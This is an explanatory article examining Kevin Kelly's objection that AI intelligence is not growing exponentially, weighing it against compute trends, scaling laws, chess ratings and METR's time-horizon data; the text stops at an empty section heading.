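# Kevin Kelly's objection that AI intelligence shows no exponential growth

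## What Kelly claimed and how it can be tested

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) assume that it is improving exponentially, which means that its abilities keep doubling in equal periods of time. If they did, they would soon far exceed human abilities. The American writer Kevin Kelly has objected for more than a decade that nobody has shown this. He says that the resources people put into AI are growing exponentially but the resulting intelligence is not.

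Kelly was the founding editor of Wired magazine and a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He made the objection most fully in an April 2017 essay for Wired's Backchannel. Kelly (2017) titled it *The AI Cargo Cult*, after the Pacific islanders who waited for wartime aircraft to return with more goods, but most readers know it by its subtitle, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*.

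### The argument in the essay

Kelly lists five assumptions he sees behind the expectation of superhuman AI and answers each with a counter-claim. The first assumption is that AI is "already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate". His answer addresses only "smarter than us", not the rate of growth. Kelly argues that intelligence consists of many abilities, so minds cannot be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns and a calculator beats anyone at arithmetic, yet neither outranks a person. If he is right, "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

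Kelly raises this objection under the fourth assumption, that intelligence can expand without limit. He takes exponential growth to mean that AI "doubles in power on some regular interval", and writes that AIs are not becoming twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. He finds no evidence of exponential growth on any measure, and asks why anyone should expect it soon if nothing shows it now. He says only the inputs, the resources that go into making AI, are growing exponentially.

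Kelly asked "a lot of AI experts" for evidence that AI intelligence was growing exponentially. He reports that they all agreed the field had no metrics for intelligence and that progress was not exponential anyway. He does not name them or say how many he asked, so their agreement is some evidence of opinion in the field around 2017 but little evidence about the growth of AI.

The only respondent Kelly names is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who helped popularise exponential curves. Kurzweil replied that AI advances through a hierarchy of levels, each requiring an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of algorithms. He argued that because engineers are achieving exponential improvement in both, the levels arrive at a steady pace. Suppose each level requires *k* times the resources of the one below it. Resources *C* are then enough to reach roughly level log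 *C* / log *k*, and if *C* doubles every two years, the level rises linearly. Kelly takes this as almost the opposite of an explosion, because exponentially growing effort raises the output only one level at a time.

Kurzweil also concluded from the same calculation that few levels remained between the machines of 2017 and the human neocortex, the part of the brain that does most of our reasoning, and he kept to his forecast of 2029. His answer supports Kelly on the resources that progress requires, but it doesn't settle how much each level adds to a system's ability. If each one doubled what a system could do, adding levels at a steady rate would produce exponential growth in ability.

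Kelly concludes that we should picture any "intelligence explosion" as a Cambrian explosion, like the burst of new animal forms some 540 million years ago, rather than a nuclear one. AI would branch into many strange kinds of mind that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman. This conclusion depends more on his first rebuttal, that intelligence has many dimensions, than on his claims about growth rates, because slow progress along a single dimension would not produce variety.

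Kelly concedes at the end of the essay that he could be wrong, that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is greater than zero, though he thinks it is very low.

### Earlier and later versions

Kelly had made the argument three years earlier, in *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, a 2014 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He wrote that he was surprised to learn that AI was not following Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles about every year and a half. Researchers could show him exponential growth in processors, computing cycles and data sets, but not in output intelligence, in part because they had no metric for it. He inferred that AI was improving "steadily, but not exponentially", which would leave people decades to adapt. He granted that the *usefulness* of AI might be growing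 exponentially, if anyone could measure that.

Kelly's 2014 text also included evidence that he dropped in 2017. He noted that tests of particular skills, such as speech recognition, existed and that their results were converging on zero error. This convergence does not necessarily mean that progress is running out. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 32 words in every 100 wrong, and its error rate halves each year, to 16, 8, 4 and then 2. Its score rises from 68 to 84, 92, 96 and 98 per cent, flattening as it nears the test's ceiling of 100. Over the same four years, the average number of words per mistake doubles annually, from about 3 to 50. Whether the machine appears to be slowing down or improving exponentially depends on which of these two reasonable measures we plot.

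Kelly has continued to make this objection since the arrival of large language models (LLMs), the systems trained to predict text behind ChatGPT and its rivals. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), a memo he wrote in November 2024 and reposted on his blog, The Technium, in August 2025, he again found "no exponential increase in artificial intelligence". He now specified that a modest improvement in reasoning takes exponentially more training data and computing power. He also called the increase in intelligence "very slow" and attributed this partly to a lack of good measurements, although poor measurement would not slow the increase itself.

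Kelly is less certain in his more recent writing. In September 2025, in *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, he still thought it very probable that intelligence is a compound of dozens or hundreds of elements, and had ChatGPT draft a table of 49. In 2026, in *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, he suspected that making neural networks larger will bring diminishing returns, but added that they have gone much further than experts expected and will probably keep surprising us. On 17 August 2026, in *Without a theory of intelligence*, he wrote that we do not know what the metric for intelligence is, or whether intelligence has one dimension or many, whereas in 2017 he had flatly asserted that it has many. In a 2026 reply on his Substack newsletter that appears to be his own, he went further, admitting that he had conflated the singularity with an intelligence explosion and saying that a sudden change of phase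 could come any day.

### Three claims in one objection

Kelly runs together three claims that call for different evidence.

1. The *no-metric claim*: nobody has a measure of intelligence as such.
2. The *no-doubling claim*: no measure of what AI systems can do doubles at regular intervals, and only the inputs grow exponentially.
3. The *no-explosion claim*: we therefore have no good reason to expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems.

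Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. They might agree that intelligence has no metric and still find that some narrower ability doubles every year. Someone else might find no doubling anywhere and still expect an explosion later, once AI systems do the research themselves. Kelly's inference assumes that visible exponential growth would come before an explosion, but he does not argue for this.

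### Four shapes of growth

Exponential growth is not necessarily fast, though people often use the word that way. A quantity that doubles every ten years grows exponentially, at about 7 per cent a year. Moore's law is remarkable for its rate. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, doubling every 18 months means growth of about 60 per cent a year, and fifty years of it produces 33 doublings, or a roughly ten-billion-fold increase.

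The table compares exponential growth with three other shapes. All four quantities start at 1. The linear one gains 1 each year, and the exponential one doubles each year. The S-shaped (or logistic) one almost doubles each year at first but has a ceiling of 100. The super-exponential one doubles in less and less time; here it grows by a factor of 2 in the first year, 3 in the second, 4 in the third and so on.

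| Year | Linear | S-shaped | Exponential | Super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 13.9 | 16 | 120 |
| 6 | 7 | 39.3 | 64 | 5,040 |
| 8 | 9 | 72.1 | 256 | 362,880 |
| 10 | 11 | 91.2 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 |

In year 2 the S-shaped and exponential columns are so close that any noise in the data would hide the difference. They differ clearly only as the S-curve nears its midpoint, in the seventh year. Disputes over AI data often arise from this similarity. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), for instance, fits an S-curve to figures that others read as exponential. The S-curve also shows that Kelly's fourth point mixes two questions, whether intelligence has a limit and whether it is growing exponentially. It may well have a limit, as he argues, and still grow exponentially for a long time before nearing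 it.

An exponential curve never reaches infinity, and it has no special moment of take-off. Kelly made a version of this point in 2006, when he complained on The Technium that exponential growth always appears to shoot upwards "just about now". A literal singularity, a date at which the quantity becomes infinite, requires growth faster than any exponential. If one doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. But some super-exponential growth, such as that in the last column of the table, stays finite forever.

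### Why doubling needs a ratio scale

Whether a doubling in a series of numbers is meaningful depends on what the numbers represent. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the standard theory, in which measuring means matching a relation among things (one AI system is at least as capable as another) with a relation among numbers (one is at least as large as another). The more structure the relation among things has, the more we can infer from the numbers. Perrier concludes that there is no general theory of measurement for AI yet, which supports Kelly's claim that intelligence has no metric.

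Temperature illustrates the three types of scale that matter here. Sorting water into cold, lukewarm and hot uses an *ordinal* scale, which gives only an order. Celsius is an *interval* scale, on which the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But its zero is just the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, which is not a doubling. Kelvin is a *ratio* scale, with equal steps and a true zero, the lowest possible temperature. "Twice as much" has a meaning only on a ratio scale. In kelvins the two temperatures are about 283 and 293, so the warmer water is about 3.5 per cent hotter.

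The series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles at each step. On a ratio scale we can change the unit, which might give 10, 20, 40, 80, and the series still doubles. On an interval scale we can also move the zero, which might give 11, 12, 14, 18. These numbers no longer double, but the differences between them (1, 2, 4) do. On an ordinal scale we can use any numbers in the right order, including 1, 2, 3, 4, so linear and exponential growth cannot be distinguished. Kelly's definition, AI that "doubles in power", therefore needs a ratio scale of AI power. The weaker claim that each gain is twice the last needs only an interval scale.

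A higher test score is good evidence of which pupil is better at mathematics, but not of how much better. The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that it would be absurd to conclude that a pupil with 6 marks out of 10 is 50 per cent better at mathematics than a pupil with 4. The marks have a true zero and equal steps, as a ratio scale requires, but the ability behind them may have neither.

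### The metric that Kelly needs too

Without a metric for intelligence, nobody can establish whether it is growing exponentially. This is as much a problem for Kelly as for the people he criticises, because he also makes claims about its rate of growth. He says that AIs are not getting twice as smart every ten years, that they improve steadily, and that the increase is very slow.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, share Kelly's view that intelligence does not reduce to one dimension. They infer that if we cannot rank intelligences along the vertical axis of a graph, then whatever the graph shows growing exponentially can't be intelligence. By the same reasoning, no graph can show intelligence growing linearly or slowly.

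Kelly's objection can be defended as a claim about the burden of proof. People who forecast an explosion from an exponential trend should provide a measure that shows the trend, and he says they had none in 2017. This is fair, and it is consistent with his claim that no metric exists. But it shows only that exponential growth is unproven, not that it is false, and it doesn't assure us that an explosion is decades away.

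Kelly can also be read literally. He writes that AI "is clearly not increasing exponentially now" and that only its inputs are, and he finds no evidence of exponential growth in intelligence "no matter how you measure it". On this reading, the no-doubling claim covers every possible measure of AI performance, and a single sound counterexample would refute it. But counterexamples are too easy to construct. If a score rises by one point a year, 2 to the power of that score doubles annually, and taking the logarithm of a doubling quantity removes the doubling. A fair test needs a measure whose zero and unit people adopted for some reason other than the shape of the curve, such as hours of human work, errors per thousand words or odds of winning a game. Each of these is much narrower than intelligence, so a regular doubling in one of them would refute the no-doubling claim as Kelly worded it,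 but not the no-metric claim.

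## Whether only the inputs to AI grow exponentially

Kelly is right that the inputs to AI grow exponentially, and they already did when he wrote. Whether the outputs grow more slowly is harder to say, because the answer depends on the unit used to measure them.

### How fast the inputs grow

The usual measure of input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* (2018) that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Their sample contained only a few record-setting systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used a much larger sample and estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. It also estimated that the cost of training them had grown by a factor of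 2.4 each year since 2016. Cost grows more slowly than compute because a dollar buys more operations each year.

Developers also learn to get more out of each operation. We can measure this algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that matching AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study from Epoch AI, found that the compute language models needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. It cites an earlier estimate of nine months for image recognition.

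| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 2012–2018 | about 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Compute for leading models | 2010–2024 | 4 to 5 times | 5 to 6 months |
| Cost of training leading models | from 2016 | 2.4 times | 9.5 months |
| Efficiency, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Efficiency, language models | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 8 months |

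Efficiency fits badly into Kelly's contrast between inputs and outputs because it is both an input to the next model and an output of research. It also has a ratio scale. If the compute needed for the same ability halves every eight months, something other than the resources is doubling. Kelly could correctly reply that a model isn't more intelligent just because it needs less compute, and he had already allowed that the usefulness of AI might grow exponentially.

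The rate of efficiency growth is also less certain than the table suggests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of published recipe and public data set from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, a doubling every 13 months. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, which is tiny by commercial standards. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson gives the example, with invented numbers, of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations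 and 4 at 10^25. The measured growth rate therefore depends on the size of the models tested.

### What the extra compute buys

Scaling laws give Kelly his best evidence. These are fitted formulas for how a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls as compute, data and model size rise. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the first influential ones in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss *L* falls as a small negative power of compute *C*:

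*L* = *k* × *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. To halve the loss, compute must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.05), which is 2^20, or about a million. Kelly has more recently complained that a modest improvement takes exponentially more data and computing power, which is a fair description of this formula.

But under a power law, when compute grows exponentially, loss still falls exponentially rather than linearly, though much more slowly than compute grows. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the formula has loss falling by about 7 per cent a year and halving roughly every nine years.

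The nine years also depend on where we put zero. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a different law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of training data, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. When developers divide their compute, *C*, optimally between size and data, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks roughly as *C*^(−0.15). Ten times the compute removes 30 per cent of this part, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute instead of a million. With the same growth in compute, it halves every three years, so progress looks three times as fast if we count only the errors that a better model could avoid.

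In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso found that increases in computing power brought smaller gains outside language. They studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement, depending on the field. Economists usually assume a power law between inputs and outputs, but here performance rose only with the logarithm of computing power. Linear gains therefore required exponential growth in computing power, as Kurzweil's answer to Kelly would lead us to expect.

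The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the costs of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, are also rising exponentially, and that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as a person. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A reader's comment on it proposes checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If the two double at the same rate, an hour's worth of work costs the same as before, and the longer tasks are a real improvement. If cost doubles faster, developers are buying part of the improvement, as Kelly suspects.

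METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a related measure in July 2026. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget beyond which human researchers would achieve more for the same money. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, while the apparent gains from agents on the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were only noise. Returns diminished quickly even for the better agents. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated the agents' horizons at between $0 and $3,000.

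METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement cost the human contestants about $2,500 of labour, and that the effort behind each successful contribution had stayed roughly stable since January 2025. At that price, 69 successive improvements, costing about $170,000, would halve the training time, and another $170,000 would halve it again. Constant effort would then produce exponential improvement, the reverse of Kelly's pattern. The estimate is rough because it relies on interviews with two contestants and a language model's guesses about the others. METR's researchers had expected the cost of each improvement to rise.

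### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Chess was one of the fields in which Thompson, Ge and Manso found linear gains, and it is also where the choice of scale is easiest to see. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's *strength*. In the underlying Bradley-Terry model, the ratio of two players' strengths is the odds that one beats the other. A player with twice your strength wins two games for every one you win.

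In the usual formula, a rating difference of *d* points means odds of 10^(*d*/400). For 120 points this is 10^0.3, almost exactly 2. If a chess program gains a steady 50 points a year, it gains 120 points, and so doubles its strength, every 2.4 years. The table follows such a program against an opponent who started level with it and never improves, with draws ignored.

| Years | Rating gained | Relative strength | Chance of winning |
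|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 2.4 | 120 | 2 | 67% |
| 4.8 | 240 | 4 | 80% |
| 7.2 | 360 | 8 | 89% |
| 9.6 | 480 | 16 | 94% |

The three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line, the strength grows exponentially, and the chance of winning levels off below 100 per cent. Ord notes that papers have described chess AI's progress as merely linear, in contrast to faster progress elsewhere, when they could equally have called it exponential.

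The rating is derived from the odds by taking their logarithm, so strength was not invented to make the curve exponential. Strength also has a ratio scale, because a player with zero strength would never win.

The findings on chess and Go also look different on this scale. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 Elo points. Exponential growth in computing power then produces only linear gains in Elo. But each 200-point gain multiplies strength by 10^0.5, or about 3.2, so strength grows as the square root of computing power. This is an ordinary power law of the kind economists assume, and under it exponential inputs produce exponential outputs that grow at half the rate.

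So Kelly was wrong to say that there was no exponential growth in AI "no matter how you measure it". Chess ratings had risen roughly linearly for decades before 2017, which means playing strength had been doubling at fairly regular intervals. He could have found this counterexample when he wrote the essay.

It doesn't follow that the programs' intelligence was doubling. Even within chess, "twice as strong" depends on what we count as a contest. The same player who wins single games at odds of 2 to 1 wins matches at odds of nearly 3 to 1 if a match goes to the first player to win two games. For intelligence in general, we don't even have an agreed contest.

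One definition of intelligence that Ord discusses would strengthen Kelly's case. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so we should measure capability per unit of input. On that view, a system that needs ten times the data and compute to become slightly more capable may have become less intelligent. But the gains in algorithmic efficiency would count as gains in intelligence, and they have been exponential.

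Taking logarithms flattens other kinds of growth too. It turns doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, into ordinary exponential growth, and a quantity that grows as the tenth power of time into one that rises ever more slowly. But it can't remove a literal singularity because, as Ord shows, if a quantity becomes infinite by some date, so does its logarithm. Changing the scale can therefore change whether AI progress is exponential, but it usually can't change whether there is a singularity. A percentage score is an exception, since it would reach only 100 on that date.

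### The loss record of 2026

Outsiders long had to guess how loss was changing in the leading commercial models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its own models' loss going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that most AI methods only make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that tracking how well models predict is therefore the key to understanding progress.

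The record uses *log-perplexity*, another name for loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We show the model the first three words and look up the probability it gives to "chocolate". We do the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

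Loss is also measured on a logarithmic scale. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent. These probabilities multiply from token to token, so over a passage of 100 tokens the model with the lower loss gives the actual text a probability about ten billion times higher.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines OpenAI's tests of 13 models on the same unseen sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after the trend changed in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Under scaling laws, if compute grows at a constant rate, loss falls by a constant percentage at best, so the drop should get smaller each year. Compute, data or algorithmic efficiency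 must therefore have grown faster than usual.

The fast gains may reflect one company catching up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) for two years, and then applied two years of research at once in a model finished around March 2026. Earlier results fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. If gw is right, progress was unusually slow in those years, and we can infer little about the future pace from the fast months that followed.

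Mowshowitz also reports Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI measured loss on code, so recent models may do well because developers train them on more of it. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 models whose weights anyone can download. Their losses on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mixture correlated strongly, so the use of code probably matters little. The size of the acceleration is less certain. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The Swedish news site adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

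Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's own curve and stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimated that among open models with equal loss, Epoch AI's score for results across many benchmarks still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of the best open models overall.

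OpenAI's models therefore kept improving in the years when their loss barely moved, and the sudden fall in loss in 2026 does not necessarily mean that ability jumped as suddenly. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in Epoch AI's benchmark score or in its own capability index. METR tentatively explains this by suggesting that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, which can raise benchmark results while loss hardly changes.

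## Whether measured AI capability has doubled at regular intervals

Kelly asked AI experts for evidence of exponential growth, and in March 2025 METR published a measure that shows it. The measure, an AI's *time horizon*, is the length of task that the AI has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Because it is measured in hours of human work, it is a fair test of Kelly's claim that AI intelligence has not been doubling.

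### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times people on the tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The first set had 170 tasks, which took people between two seconds and eight hours. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and software scores the results.

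METR next fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The odds of success on a task of length *t* are:

odds = (*h*/*t*)^*β*

Here *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are even. If *β* is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance, of completing a 15-minute task, and a 20 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task.

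Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR estimates the horizons without using the release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

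### Fifteen doublings in seven years

METR reported in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The earliest model in the series, OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). By the spring of 2026, 86 months later, the best models had reached about 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure. That is 28,800 times GPT-2's horizon, or almost 15 doublings, with an average of 5.8 months per doubling.

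We can check whether the growth was closer to linear or exponential by drawing both paths between these two end points and comparing them with METR's estimates for the models in between.

| Model | Released | Linear path | Exponential path | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9 hours | 12 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 14 hours | 3.9 hours | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14.5 hours | 6 hours | 3.6 hours |

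The linear path is off by a factor of about 150 for GPT-4. The exponential path is much closer, but all three estimates lie below it because the horizon grew more slowly at first and faster later.

METR's January 2026 revision shows the same acceleration. METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The intervals between doublings of the horizon have therefore become shorter instead of staying regular, which does not support Kelly's view that growth was slower than exponential.

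Part of the speedup comes from the new tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the others.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. If every time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with these uncertainties in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, whereas a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that grows with task length could still change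 the slope. This might happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

By 2026 the best models were succeeding at most of METR's tasks. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

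Cotra's article also records a forecast she made in January 2026. She calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, in case growth had sped up, but within two months she thought this was much too low.

METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They add much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a working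 week is 40 hours, the horizon is already twice what the older trend implied for the end of 2026. These figures are second-hand and come from a different set of tasks than the older trend.

The series starts in 2019, so it cannot show that Kelly was wrong in 2017. But he repeated the objection in November 2024, and by February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour, nearly 11 doublings above GPT-2's.

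### An S-curve through the same data

Since an S-curve looks exponential at first, the trend could be about to level off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found that it passed its midpoint on 6 June 2025.

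An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so we can estimate where theirs would level off. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. If the curve's midpoint fell between them, at about 100 minutes, its ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

Within days of the paper's appearance, Claude Opus 4.6 reached more than three times that ceiling. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is not quite fair. On the revised set, o3 and GPT-5 had horizons of 121 and 214 minutes, which would put the curve's midpoint at about 160 minutes and its ceiling at nearly five and a half hours. That ceiling is just inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, so this model alone doesn't rule the curve out, but a model with a horizon of a working week would.

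The S-curve's midpoint comes early largely because Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, whereas METR minimises it in logarithms. GPT-4's horizon is 5.4 minutes on the original tasks, and GPT-5's is 138 minutes. If a curve gives half the true horizon for both, the two errors are equal in logarithms, but in minutes they are 2.7 and 69. After squaring, the error for GPT-5 counts about 650 times as much. The S-curve therefore follows the newest few models closely and can miss the older ones by large factors with little effect on the total squared error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in methods makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves on the same data they had fitted them to.

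METR replies that nobody can estimate a ceiling for growth that has not yet begun to slow, because tiny changes in the early data produce very different estimates. This is a reason to doubt any particular forecast of a plateau, but it also means the data cannot rule out a plateau at some higher level.

Ge and colleagues also give a reason to expect a slowdown. They treat ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for *reasoning*, the ability to work through a problem in writing before answering, which developers began to train directly in 2024. As the first curve flattened, the second kept ability rising. Their combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. The growth reported in November is evidence against that timing, but it does not rule out the general idea. If the trend consists of successive S-curves,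 it will continue only while developers keep finding new techniques, which we cannot predict from a line fitted to past horizons.

### Steady points and growing multiples

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many more tests. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates both by fitting all the results together. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The scale's zero is therefore arbitrary, so doubling a model's ECI would not mean doubling its capability.

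Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with 8 before. The ECI behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two straight lines it forms on a graph correspond to exponential growth in the horizon, though they may look like the steady improvement Kelly describes. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points while the horizon grew 61-fold, or nearly six doublings, which is about 4 points per doubling. At this rate, 8 points a year means that the horizon doubles every six months, and 15 points a year means that it doubles every three months or so.

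Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration more carefully. The researchers fitted eight types of curve to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They fitted each curve to earlier data and scored it on how well it predicted the following six months. On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

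WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not specially trained their models for these conditions. However, it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The comparison also did not test for a plateau, since none of the eight curves has a ceiling.

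Progress may have accelerated further at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress on AECI, an index of benchmark results for Anthropic's models, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The cause is uncertain. Outsiders can check little of METR's wider assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

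### How much harder a longer task is

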